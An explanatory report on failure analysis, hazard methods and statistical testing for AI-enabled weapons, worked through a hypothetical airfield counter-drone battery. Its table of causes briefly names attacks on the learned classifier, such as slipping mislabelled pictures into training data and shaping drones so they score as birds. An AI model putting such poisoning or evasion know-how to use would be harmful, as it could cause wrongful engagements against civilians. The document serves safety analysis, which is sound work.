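# Failure analysis, risk assessment and safeguards for AI-enabled weapons

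## AI-enabled weapons and how they can fail

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon system in which a machine-learned component helps to detect, identify, track, select or engage targets. Armed forces already use such weapons. The Russian Lancet, a drone that finds a target and crashes into it, reportedly carries AI targeting software and has been widely used in Ukraine (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*). Like any weapon, an AI-enabled one can strike the wrong thing because a part breaks, the crew makes a mistake or the enemy interferes, but it can also do so because the learned component produces a wrong output from good data. Failure analysis identifies how such failures could happen, and risk assessment estimates how likely and how harmful they would be. A safeguard is any design feature,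 limit on use, security control or procedure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful.

### One track, from detection to engagement

A hypothetical counter-drone battery guards a military airfield. A civil airport lies a few kilometres to the east, and light aircraft and air ambulances cross the area every day. The battery has a radar, cameras, a learned classifier, a fire-control computer, satellite-guided interceptors and a console with one operator.

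The radar picks up an echo 6 km away. A single echo could come from a bird or rain, so the radar's software joins successive echoes that fit a single moving object into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, height, speed and heading. This track shows an object heading straight for the battery at 40 metres per second. The camera mount uses the estimated position to aim the cameras, which show a dark speck with what may be four arms.

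Pictures and track data go to the classifier, the only learned component in the battery. It gives a score to each of four labels: drone, bird, crewed aircraft and other. A "drone" score of 0.93 may not mean that the label has a 93% chance of being right, and only testing can show how often it is. The fire-control computer treats any object with a "drone" score above 0.90 as a possible target. It predicts the object's path, works out where an interceptor could meet it, and checks that neither the interceptor nor the debris would enter a no-fire sector around the civil approach route. The console then shows the operator the track, the picture and the label. If the operator approves, an interceptor flies to the meeting point by satellite navigation, takes corrections over a radio link, and detonates. It has no seeker, so it depends on the computer and satellite navigation to reach the target.

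The distances and speeds involved limit how long the operator has to decide. The commander wants the drone intercepted at least 2 km away. Starting from 6 km and flying at 40 metres per second, the drone reaches that distance in 100 seconds. An interceptor averaging 80 metres per second needs 25 seconds to cover the 2 km, so it must launch within the first 75 seconds. Tracking and classification take 15 of those, which leaves the operator 60 seconds to decide. If twelve drones arrive together, the operator has an average of 5 seconds for each.

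### Failure, hazard and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from two US Department of Defense documents. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy for weapons with autonomous functions. MIL-STD-882E, the department's standard for system safety, covers hazards in both hardware and software. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement, lists a September 2023 revision of the standard as the latest.

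The directive defines failure broadly as any actual or perceived loss of intended function, or any inability to perform as intended or designed. The battery fails if it fires at an air ambulance or lets an armed drone through. A failure mode is a specific way a part or function can go wrong, such as the classifier labeling a helicopter as a drone. An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The directive also includes unacceptable collateral damage in this term, so it could cover an interceptor destroying the right drone above a crowded terminal.

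A hazard is a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage. An air ambulance that is within range and labelled "drone" is a hazard, even though nobody has yet been harmed. Risk combines the severity of a harmful event with its probability, and MIL-STD-882E expresses it as a code that pairs a severity category with a probability level. A briefing on the standard from NDIA, the US National Defense Industrial Association, puts the "improbable" level at less than one in a million. According to the briefing, training, doctrine and warning labels can never move a hazard to level F, the level for hazards that no longer exist. A well-drilled operator of the battery can therefore lower the risk to the air ambulance, but only a change to the weapon or its surroundings can remove the hazard.

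Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place and that a named official must accept. The older edition of the standard, posted as the Department of Defense's *MIL STD 882D System Safety* (2016), required developers to report this risk to the appropriate authority for acceptance. The current edition dropped the term "residual mishap risk", according to the slides in NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), but the idea remains useful because no armed battery has zero risk. The Department of Defense says in its directive that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still doing the mission, and does not mean never engaging targets. A battery that never fired would not endanger air ambulances, but it would not protect the airfield either. Raising the classifier's threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 makes a smaller version of the same trade-off, sparing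 more helicopters but missing more drones.

### Malfunction, error without malfunction, and enemy action

Suppose the interceptor destroys an air ambulance. Investigators might find that a motor in the camera mount had stuck, so the camera filmed a drone beside the helicopter and the classifier labelled the wrong object. This would be a malfunction, meaning that a part or program departed from its specification. They might instead find that everything worked to specification, but the classifier mistook a small helicopter, seen head-on against a low sun, for a drone. This would be an error without malfunction. The cause might also be enemy action, such as broadcasting false satellite signals that drew the interceptor off course.

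A worn-out camera motor, a classifier error and an enemy attack would leave much the same wreckage, but assessing the risk of each requires different evidence. Engineers can run a hundred camera motors until they wear out and calculate a failure rate. A classifier that misidentifies a helicopter crossing the sun has no fixed error rate, since it may repeat the mistake every time similar conditions occur and never otherwise. The frequency of the error therefore depends on the traffic and the weather. An enemy looks for a weakness and exploits it deliberately at the worst moment, so past frequency is a poor guide to future attacks.

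The directive gives its own, finer list of causes. Applied to the battery, it comes out as follows.

| Cause in the directive | What it could look like at the battery | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | A crew member types the wrong coordinates for the no-fire sector | Error without malfunction |
| Faulty human-machine interaction | Two close tracks overlap on the screen; the operator reads one label and approves the other track | Error without malfunction |
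| Malfunction | The camera mount sticks and films the wrong patch of sky | Malfunction |
| Degraded communications | The radar link drops updates, and fire control works from an old position | Malfunction, weather or enemy action |
| Software coding error | A program reads a height in feet as metres | Malfunction |
| Cyber attack | An intruder deletes the no-fire sector through a maintenance laptop | Enemy action |
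| Supply-chain infiltration | An enemy agent at a supplier slips mislabelled pictures into the training data | Enemy action |
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns the satellite signal, and the interceptor loses its position | Enemy action |
| Spoofing | The interceptor accepts a false satellite signal as real and drifts towards the civil approach | Enemy action |
| Decoys | Cheap foam gliders draw fire until the launcher is empty | Enemy action |
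| Other enemy countermeasures | The enemy shapes and paints a drone so that the classifier scores it as a bird | Enemy action |
| Unanticipated situations | Firefighting drones enter the area during a wildfire | Error without malfunction |

The case of the helicopter against the low sun does not fit neatly into this table. No part malfunctioned, no programmer made a coding error, and a helicopter near an airfield at sunset is hardly unanticipated. The list is explicitly incomplete, so the directive does not exclude such a case, but its categories suit an older kind of machine. The categories are themselves old. In November 2012, the Federation of American Scientists quoted nearly the same wording from the first version of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the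 directive within 90 days and a review every year thereafter.

### Why a learned component is different

A programmer wrote the no-fire rule in the fire-control computer, which prevents a launch if the predicted path enters the sector. A reviewer can read that line of code, trace it to a written requirement, and test it with one track 10 metres inside the boundary and another 10 metres outside. If the rule fails, someone can find and fix the faulty line.

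No such line exists for telling a drone from a helicopter. Engineers collect thousands of pictures, people label them, and a training program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights, often millions of them) until the network's labels mostly agree with the people's. In symbols, for pictures x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, and a network f with weights w, training looks for weights that make this average small:

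L(w) = (1/n) · Σ loss( f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ )

The loss is a penalty that grows as the network's scores move away from the right label. The program calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats.

The sum includes only pictures in the collection, so training favours whatever pattern separates drones from helicopters in those pictures, including patterns no engineer would have chosen. If most of the drone pictures come from a desert range and most of the helicopter pictures from a wooded base, the background may distinguish them almost as well as the rotor does. A low value of L therefore does not guarantee accurate classification of pictures outside the collection.

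Inspecting the finished network does not show which pattern it uses, because the inspector sees weights rather than rules. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this opacity, and argue that it makes failures hard to detect as well as explain. The classifier can call the air ambulance a drone even when its processor, code and camera all work as designed, so there may be no bug to fix. The usual remedy is to add better data and retrain, but this changes weights that other answers also depend on, so the retrained classifier could misidentify a bird it used to recognise. The directive calls for a system to be tested again after its operating state changes, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of a possible cause.

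### Distribution shift and the operating envelope

The battery's weights stay fixed between updates, but the conditions it operates in can change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Winter fog, a new type of drone or a replacement camera with a different lens could cause one at the airfield. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In their less obvious second scenario, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but check it only in temperate Europe, and keep tuning it until it does well there. The tuning can reduce its performance in the tropics, even though the training data covered them. These examples are hypothetical, but the weakness they illustrate, which engineers call brittleness, is well documented in civilian AI.

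A shift can also change how common each kind of object is without changing how the objects look. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of drones and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On a test range with 500 drones and 500 other objects, it raises 475 correct alerts and 5 false ones. At the airfield, 10,000 tracks might include 10 drones. With the same error rates, the classifier raises nine or ten correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so an operator who learned to trust its alerts on the range would be wrong to trust them at the airfield.

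For this reason engineers state an operating envelope, the conditions of place, weather, targets, surroundings and enemy action in which tests have shown the system to work. The battery's envelope might specify visibility above 3 km, drones between 1 and 25 kg, no more than twelve tracks at once and no satellite jamming. Similarly, under the Department of Defense's directive, a substantial change in a weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures can mean that an earlier approval no longer covers it, and someone must watch for changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures.

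The operating envelope is harder to define for a learned component than for a motor. Engineers know that heat, dust and vibration wear motors out, so they can set limits on each. A brittle model may fail because of a change that a person would think irrelevant, such as the colour of the runway lights, and engineers cannot set a limit for a condition they have not thought of. Staying inside the envelope is therefore good evidence that a learned component is safe, but weaker evidence than it would be for a motor.

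### AI-enabled and autonomous are different properties

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition depends on who selects the target, not how the software was made. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US categories are likewise based on the operator's role rather than technical sophistication. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone that homes in on enemy radars, arguably counts as autonomous, though Simmons-Edler and colleagues class it as a conventional weapon with simple, predictable tracking.

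The battery as described so far is the reverse case. It is AI-enabled but semi-autonomous, because it engages only what the operator has selected. If it had a second mode for mass attacks, in which it fires unless the operator stops it, switching to that mode would make it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The classifier would have the same weights and make the same mistakes, but the battery could act on a mistake without a person's approval. Real weapons can also be used in both ways. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

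Even in the semi-autonomous mode, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, instead of selecting each target individually. Just Security raises the question of whether a swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it if the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. At the airfield, the operator might approve a flight of twelve drones just before an air ambulance crosses behind them. The tracking software and the classifier would then determine whether the helicopter is counted as part of the group.

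NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official's June 2026 statement that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement does not cover how often the AI's recommendations are wrong, and an operator with 5 seconds per track has little else to go on. CSIS would treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That seems the right boundary for failure analysis, because the classifier can cause an unintended engagement whether it runs in the launcher or in a command post miles away.

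In a legal review, a state examines whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that treaty's parties to conduct these reviews. For the battery, the answer depends on how often the classifier mistakes civil aircraft for drones, in what conditions, and how often the operator catches the mistake, none of which lawyers can learn from its design drawings. In the United States, that evidence needs to be ready early because a September 2026 memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the required information, as ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports.

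## Hazard analysis on paper

Before anyone builds or fires the weapon, engineers can use design drawings to list what might go wrong, trace how it could lead to an unintended engagement, and identify missing safeguards. They cannot tell from the drawings how often the battery's classifier will mistake a helicopter for a drone. The older methods of hazard analysis suit machines whose parts wear out and whose programs people can read, so they apply only partly to learned components.

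### Failure mode and effects analysis

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list every component of the battery, write down each way it could fail, and trace the effects of each failure up to the whole weapon. In a common version, they then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect before it does harm. They multiply the three scores and work on the failure modes with the highest products first.

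| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Console | Screen freezes for several seconds | Operator approves too late and a drone gets through | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Classifier | Labels an air ambulance as a drone | Operator may approve an attack on it | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Camera mount | Sticks, and films a drone beside the tracked helicopter | Classifier and operator both judge the wrong object | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
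| Radio link | Drops corrections in flight | Interceptor flies to an out-of-date meeting point | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |

The products rank the frozen screen above the air ambulance, but that ranking means very little because the scores are ordinal. They put failures in order without showing how far apart they are, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. If the engineers relabelled the top of the severity scale 20 instead of 10, the order of severities would stay the same, and the change would add no information about the battery. Yet the classifier row would rise to 160 and the camera row to 120, putting both above the screen.

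The list is useful even without the products, because it makes engineers think about every component in turn. But it covers one failure at a time, so it is a poor way to find harm that occurs only when two things go wrong together.

### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event, here an attack on a harmless object, back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. At the top of the battery's tree, an OR gate joins three possibilities: the operator approves an attack on a harmless object, an interceptor launches without approval, or an interceptor aimed at a real drone hits something else. The main route to a wrongful approval is an AND gate that requires the classifier to label the object a drone and the operator to miss the mistake.

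Suppose 10,000 tracks cross the area in a busy month, of which 100 are drones and 9,900 are harmless. The classifier wrongly labels 1% of the harmless objects as drones, which makes 99 false alerts. In trials with unlabelled pictures, operators took 1 harmless object in 10 for a drone. If nothing else stops a launch, the tree gives:

9,900 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 9.9

That is about 10 wrongful engagements a month, most of them probably against birds. The calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Without that assumption, the rule for an AND gate is:

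P(C and O) = P(C) × P(O given C)

Here C means the classifier is wrong and O means the operator is wrong. The trials measured P(O), the operator's error rate with no label on the screen. The tree should use P(O given C), the operator's error rate when the console already shows a false "drone" label. If operators accept half of the false labels, the result is 9,900 × 0.01 × 0.5, or about 50 wrongful engagements a month, even though neither the classifier nor the operator's eyesight has become worse.

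Even without over-reliance on the machine, the operator's errors may not be independent of the classifier's, because both use the same camera. Suppose a low sun shines into the lens on a tenth of the harmless tracks, and 80 of the classifier's 99 errors fall in that tenth. In that light the operator mistakes 55% of harmless objects for drones, against 5% the rest of the time. Averaged over all harmless tracks, the classifier is still wrong 1% of the time and the operator 10%. But the expected number of wrongful engagements is 80 × 0.55 + 19 × 0.05, or about 45, even though the operator ignores the classifier's label.

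A common cause is a single condition, such as sun glare, that can make several safeguards fail at once. A fault tree can include common causes if the analyst thinks to add them. One way to look for them is to list the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that can produce the unwanted event. A classifier error plus an operator error is a cut set of two, so the operator appears to be a backup. But when a drone is flying near a helicopter, a stuck camera mount can be a cut set of one, because the interceptor can fly to the helicopter even though the classifier correctly labels the drone in the picture and the operator correctly agrees.

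### System-theoretic process analysis

Analysts mostly use failure tables and fault trees to look for something that fails. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. A component can work perfectly and still receive or give a dangerous command. Mutuel's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the US Army's Aviation and Missile Command, divides the method into four steps.

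The team first decides which losses matter and which hazards could lead to them. For the battery, the losses would include the lives of people in civil aircraft, and one hazard would be an interceptor flying towards a point that a civil aircraft is about to reach. The team then draws the control structure, showing who commands what and what information comes back. At the battery, the commander directs the operator, the operator directs the fire-control computer, and the computer directs the interceptor, while the radar and cameras send information the other way.

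The third step is to go through the commands and ask how each could be unsafe. There are four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example at the battery |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | An air ambulance enters the interceptor's path, and nobody orders the interceptor to turn away |
| Somebody gives it when it is dangerous | The operator approves an attack on a helicopter labelled "drone" |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The operator approves an attack on a real drone just after an air ambulance has moved in behind it |
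| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Approval to attack a flight of twelve drones stays in force after the last one falls, and covers the next object that the software adds to the group |

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe command might occur. The software may keep an approval open too long, even with no broken part or coding error, because nobody wrote a requirement to close it. The team can then write the missing constraint, for example that an approval lapses after ten seconds or whenever a new object joins the group. In another scenario, the civil control tower might know that an air ambulance has taken off but have no line to the battery. A table of failure modes would probably miss this, because it lists the ways that existing parts can fail, and this line was never installed.

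STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot show which of its scenarios deserves the most money. Its results also depend heavily on who takes part. A team without an air traffic controller, for example, might never consider the control tower. Mutuel advises including people from operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and having them question their own assumptions.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

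US weapons programmes rate how serious hazards are using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could cause lost working days or a loss of at least $100,000, and negligible if it falls below that. The standard also has criteria for environmental damage. A matrix then assigns a risk level to each combination of severity and probability.

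| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) | Eliminated (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

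An attack on an air ambulance is catastrophic because it could kill people. If it were likely to happen often in the battery's life, its code would be 1A and the risk high. Better design might make it improbable, but its code would then be 1E, which is still a medium risk. This matrix never rates a hazard that could kill someone as low risk, so the engineers have to eliminate the hazard or find someone willing to accept at least a medium risk.

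Looking up a cell avoids the arithmetic problem of multiplying ordinal scores, but the analyst still has to choose the right column. The "improbable" level is for accidents that may never happen in the life of an item, but an analyst could easily apply its one-in-a-million limit to each track instead. At 9,900 harmless tracks a month, the battery would process nearly 1.2 million in ten years, so a one-in-a-million chance per track would mean about one wrongful engagement in that time. The Department of Defense requires programmes to document every numerical definition of probability they use, so that others can catch such mistakes.

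### Rating software by how much it controls

For software, the standard treats severity and probability as insufficient. It says that the probability of a software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". This applies to software in general, not just learned components. Engineers therefore combine the severity of the possible accident with a software control category, which describes how much the software can do before anyone or anything else can intervene. The combination gives a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

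| Control category | What the software does | Index if catastrophic | If critical | If marginal | If negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no opportunity for a safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
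| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who does not need to act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

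The index sets the level of rigour, meaning how much analysis and testing the developers must do. For index 1, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. For index 2, they need not analyse the code, and for index 3, they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work.

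A developer might put the battery's classifier in category 3 because a person must approve each launch. But category 3 requires independent backups, and an operator who sees the same picture as the classifier, with its label alongside, and has 5 seconds to decide is not very independent. Category 2 seems more accurate. Since a mistake could kill people, the index would then be 1 instead of 2, and the developers would have to analyse the code. The assumption that made the difference between 10 and 50 wrongful engagements in the fault tree therefore also determines how much work the developers have to do.

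Incomplete tasks for index 1 do not automatically stop the weapon. The programme manager must record the software's contribution as a high risk, then decide whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a case for accepting the risk.

### Who accepts the risk, and under which edition

An authorised official must accept each known risk before the weapon exposes anyone to it. If the risk is serious or high, a representative of the weapon's users must agree first. MIL-STD-882E leaves naming the officials to separate instructions. Usually, the acquisition executive of the Army, Navy or Air Force accepts high risks, a program executive officer responsible for a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts the rest. Service documents fit this pattern. A Navy instruction (2007) gave high risks to an assistant secretary, and an Air Force supplement (2023) requires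 an Air Force centre to keep a database of high and serious risks that acquisition executives and program executive officers have accepted.

The current edition is still the September 2023 revision, Change 1, which a standards catalogue lists as the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, Change 1 added a definition of civilian harm. It covers civilian casualties, damage to civilian objects and, where practicable, harm to the services that civilian life depends on. For the battery, that could include grounding the air ambulances as well as shooting one down. Programmes must now write any civilian-harm requirements into their specifications and pass them on to subcontractors.

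Change 1 left the standard without guidance on machine learning, as Green (2023) noted the following month in a conference talk, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*. Air Force staff had drafted a revision F in January 2021, with a cover letter that called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". Their draft brought AI into the software safety process, but its criticality index for AI was unfinished.

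A joint working group later took on updating the standard. Slides that NDIA posted from an October 2024 conference show that a technical team had identified 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E. The working group had not decided whether to revise the standard, cancel it in favour of a non-government one, or replace only parts of it. If the department kept the standard, the Air Force would prepare revision F in increments and then consider a revision G. The department appears not to have published revision F since, and a 1 May supplement from the Air Force (2026) still cites MIL-STD-882E.

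### Attempts to adapt the methods to machine learning

Engineers in the Navy and Army have tried to fit existing hazard analysis methods to learned components. Nagy and Sivapragasam, who worked at naval weapons centres in California and Virginia, examined functional hazard analysis in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021). This method lists a system's functions and assigns each one a severity, a control category and a criticality index. For a test case that resembles a guided weapon, they invented two delivery robots that walk most of the way by satellite navigation and then use an image-recognition network to reach one particular person. Handing the package to anyone else counts as a catastrophic accident.

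The method identified the safety-critical functions as well as it does for ordinary software, because neither the severity of an accident nor the degree of control depends on how the software was made. The required level of rigour was harder to meet. Analysing code for index 1 includes checking that tests have exercised the conditions behind each decision in the program, but a trained network has no readable decisions of that kind. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that the full set of tasks would probably be impossible to complete for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe.

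Their main remedy is to give the learned function less control. Developers would have to explain why ordinary code could not do the job, and why a person or a conventional device could not check the result. They would also answer questions about the training data, such as whether it includes the corrupted messages the function might receive from other components. At the battery, an analyst might ask what the classifier does when the radar sends no height, and whether its training data included such cases.

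The robots were fictional, and the team was still building the software when it published, so this tested the paperwork more than a weapon. Green describes a later version by Nagy, which still used a pair of delivery robots as its example. It has fourteen level-of-rigour tasks, spread over five stages from requirements to testing.

In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021), a group of students at the Naval Postgraduate School, studied software that advises crews during air and missile defence. They divided an engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and checking whether the target was destroyed. They then drew trees of failure modes for a ballistic missile attack, a drone swarm approaching a warship, and an airfield where the local AI disagrees with one at a higher command.

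The study identified 29 failure modes, all involving the communication stage, where the software and the crew settle on a response. In one scenario, an enemy repeatedly sends harmless drones until the software learns to ignore them, and then sends armed ones. The weights of the battery's classifier do not change in use, so this trick would work against it only if engineers retrained it on pictures from those flights.

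The ratings are less convincing than the list. The system was hypothetical and the students described its risks as unquantifiable, so they based the ratings on their own experience. In their concluding chapter they say the bias problem in the airfield scenario has a low probability, but they later score bias as medium-high. Cruz and colleagues also suggest that attacking harmless drones may not be a safety concern in itself, though it could provoke an enemy attack that kills people. That might be reasonable for a warship facing surveillance drones, but it would be a dangerous assumption beside a civil airport, because a hazard analysis only addresses outcomes that it counts as losses.

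The Army's adaptation deals with that problem at the start, when analysts identify who could lose what. Mutuel lists noncombatants alongside commanders, aircrew, maintenance staff and soldiers on the ground. The briefing fits STPA into the eight-step process of MIL-STD-882E and considers the equipment together with how soldiers use it, whereas the Army had tended to assess the two separately. The Army's safety office applied the method to its future vertical lift aircraft and the systems around them, including drones that an aircraft would launch. The work revealed missing interfaces and generated test cases spanning several engineering disciplines.

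This is the best evidence of the three because the analysts worked on a real development effort, but it is still thin. The briefing does not describe the missing interfaces or compare STPA with another method on the same design. The Army cancelled the reconnaissance aircraft at the centre of the example in February 2024, so the analysis cannot be checked against the aircraft's record in service. Mutuel concludes that such methods offer a way forward but "not a complete solution".

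### Analysis without a failure rate

The main objection to using these methods on a learned component is that, unlike a camera motor, it has no fixed failure rate to look up. The classifier's 1% came from a particular mixture of birds, aircraft and weather, and may be wrong by a large factor elsewhere. Putting it in a fault tree can make a guess look like a measurement. Green also repeats a broader lesson from Leveson's work, that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety even for conventional systems.

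Much of the analysis does not use error rates, although the objection is right about those numbers. An approval that never lapses and the missing line to the control tower are design faults whatever the classifier's error rate. The naval engineers could identify safety-critical functions, and the Army's analysts found missing interfaces, without knowing any error rates. The methods seem well worth using on AI-enabled weapons for this kind of analysis.

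None of the three efforts reports planting known flaws in a design to see how many the analysts would find, so it is unclear how much the analyses miss. Some constraints are easy to write but very hard to enforce. Any competent team would write that the classifier must not label a crewed aircraft as a drone, but engineers cannot write that rule into a network's weights. They can put a related rule outside the network, such as having the fire-control computer refuse to launch at anything that broadcasts a civil aircraft's identification signal. A reviewer can read and test that rule, and a low sun does not affect it, but it does not protect a light aircraft whose transmitter is off.

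For those aircraft, the risk still depends on the classifier and the operator, and an official has to decide whether to accept it. That decision depends heavily on whether the battery would make 50 wrongful engagements a month or one in ten years. The fault tree shows that the official needs to know how often the classifier is wrong at this airfield and how often the operator approves an attack when it is. Engineers have to get both figures from trials.

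## Statistical testing of performance and error rates

Testers estimate the error rate of the battery's classifier by running it on tracks of known identity and counting the mistakes. The implications for the airfield depend on how common drones are there, how many tracks the testers used, and how closely those tracks resembled the real traffic.

### False alarms, missed targets and precision

A false alarm occurs when the classifier labels a harmless object as a drone. A missed target occurs when the classifier labels a hostile drone as something else. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of hostile drones that the classifier catches. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Both terms appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled systems.

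This example uses the fault tree's busy month, with 100 hostile drones among 10,000 tracks, and the earlier rates of 95% detection and 1% false alarms.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 99 | 194 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,801 | 9,806 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 95/194, or 49%, so about half of all alarms are wrong. The 1% is a share of harmless objects, while the operator sees only alarms and needs to know what share of those are false. That share depends heavily on the base rate, which is the proportion of tracks that are hostile. For a base rate b, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f:

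precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

| Base rate | Precision with 95% detection and 1% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

At a base rate of 1%, the classifier would have to raise no more than 5 false alarms a month, instead of 99, for 95% of its alarms to be right. That is about 1 false alarm for every 2,000 harmless objects. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is a poor measure of this problem. The classifier is 98.96% accurate, but a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate.

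Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but misses more drones, so a test has to report both. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a contractor with an incentive to build a chemical-agent detector that catches as many attacks as possible. The contractor would then penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms could make the detector unusable. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) found a similar trade-off between two sizes of one drone detector. The small version missed 42% of drones, and 37% of its detections were false. The large version missed 54%, but only 3% of its detections were false.

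### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 93% of the objects it scores at about 0.93 for "drone" should be drones. To check this, testers group the results into narrow score bands and compare the scores in each band with the share of objects that are actually drones. If only 120 of the 200 objects scored between 0.90 and 0.95 are drones, the classifier is overconfident in that band.

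Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose that on a test range where half of the objects are drones, 93% of the objects with a score of 0.93 are drones, which is odds of about 13 to 1. At the airfield there are 99 harmless objects for every drone. If each kind of object looks the same in both places, the odds for that score fall to about 13 to 99, or a 12% chance that the object is a drone. Engineers can correct the scores for this, but only if they know the airfield's base rate, and an attack would change it within minutes.

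### How many trials are enough

Suppose the classifier has the same chance p of a false alarm on each harmless track, and that each track is independent of the others. The chance of n tracks in a row without a false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually reject any value of p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

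p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1 in 100. The true rate could be much lower. The 95% means that a classifier with an error rate at or above the bound would complete the trials without a failure at most one time in twenty. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials if there are no failures, 4,700 if there is one, and 6,300 if there are two.

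The battery's classifier errs too often to expect a test without errors, so its testers would calculate a range for its false alarm rate instead. If they see 10 false alarms on 1,000 harmless tracks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. At the airfield, that means about 50 to 180 false alarms a month.

The fault tree also requires the probability that an operator approves an attack after a false alarm, and these 1,000 tracks provide only ten false alarms from which to estimate it. If operators approve five of the ten, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 81%. A better trial would plant a few hundred false labels on a simulated console. The testers would have to scatter them among many correct labels, because operators who see a false one every minute will stop trusting the machine.

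### Trials that resemble the intended use

The 3/n rule applies only to the mix of conditions sampled in the trials. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the term "operational profile" for how often each kind of input occurs in use. They measure reliability as the probability that a classifier mislabels an input drawn at random from that profile. Their method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates the chance of an error in each cell, and weights each estimate by how often inputs fall in that cell.

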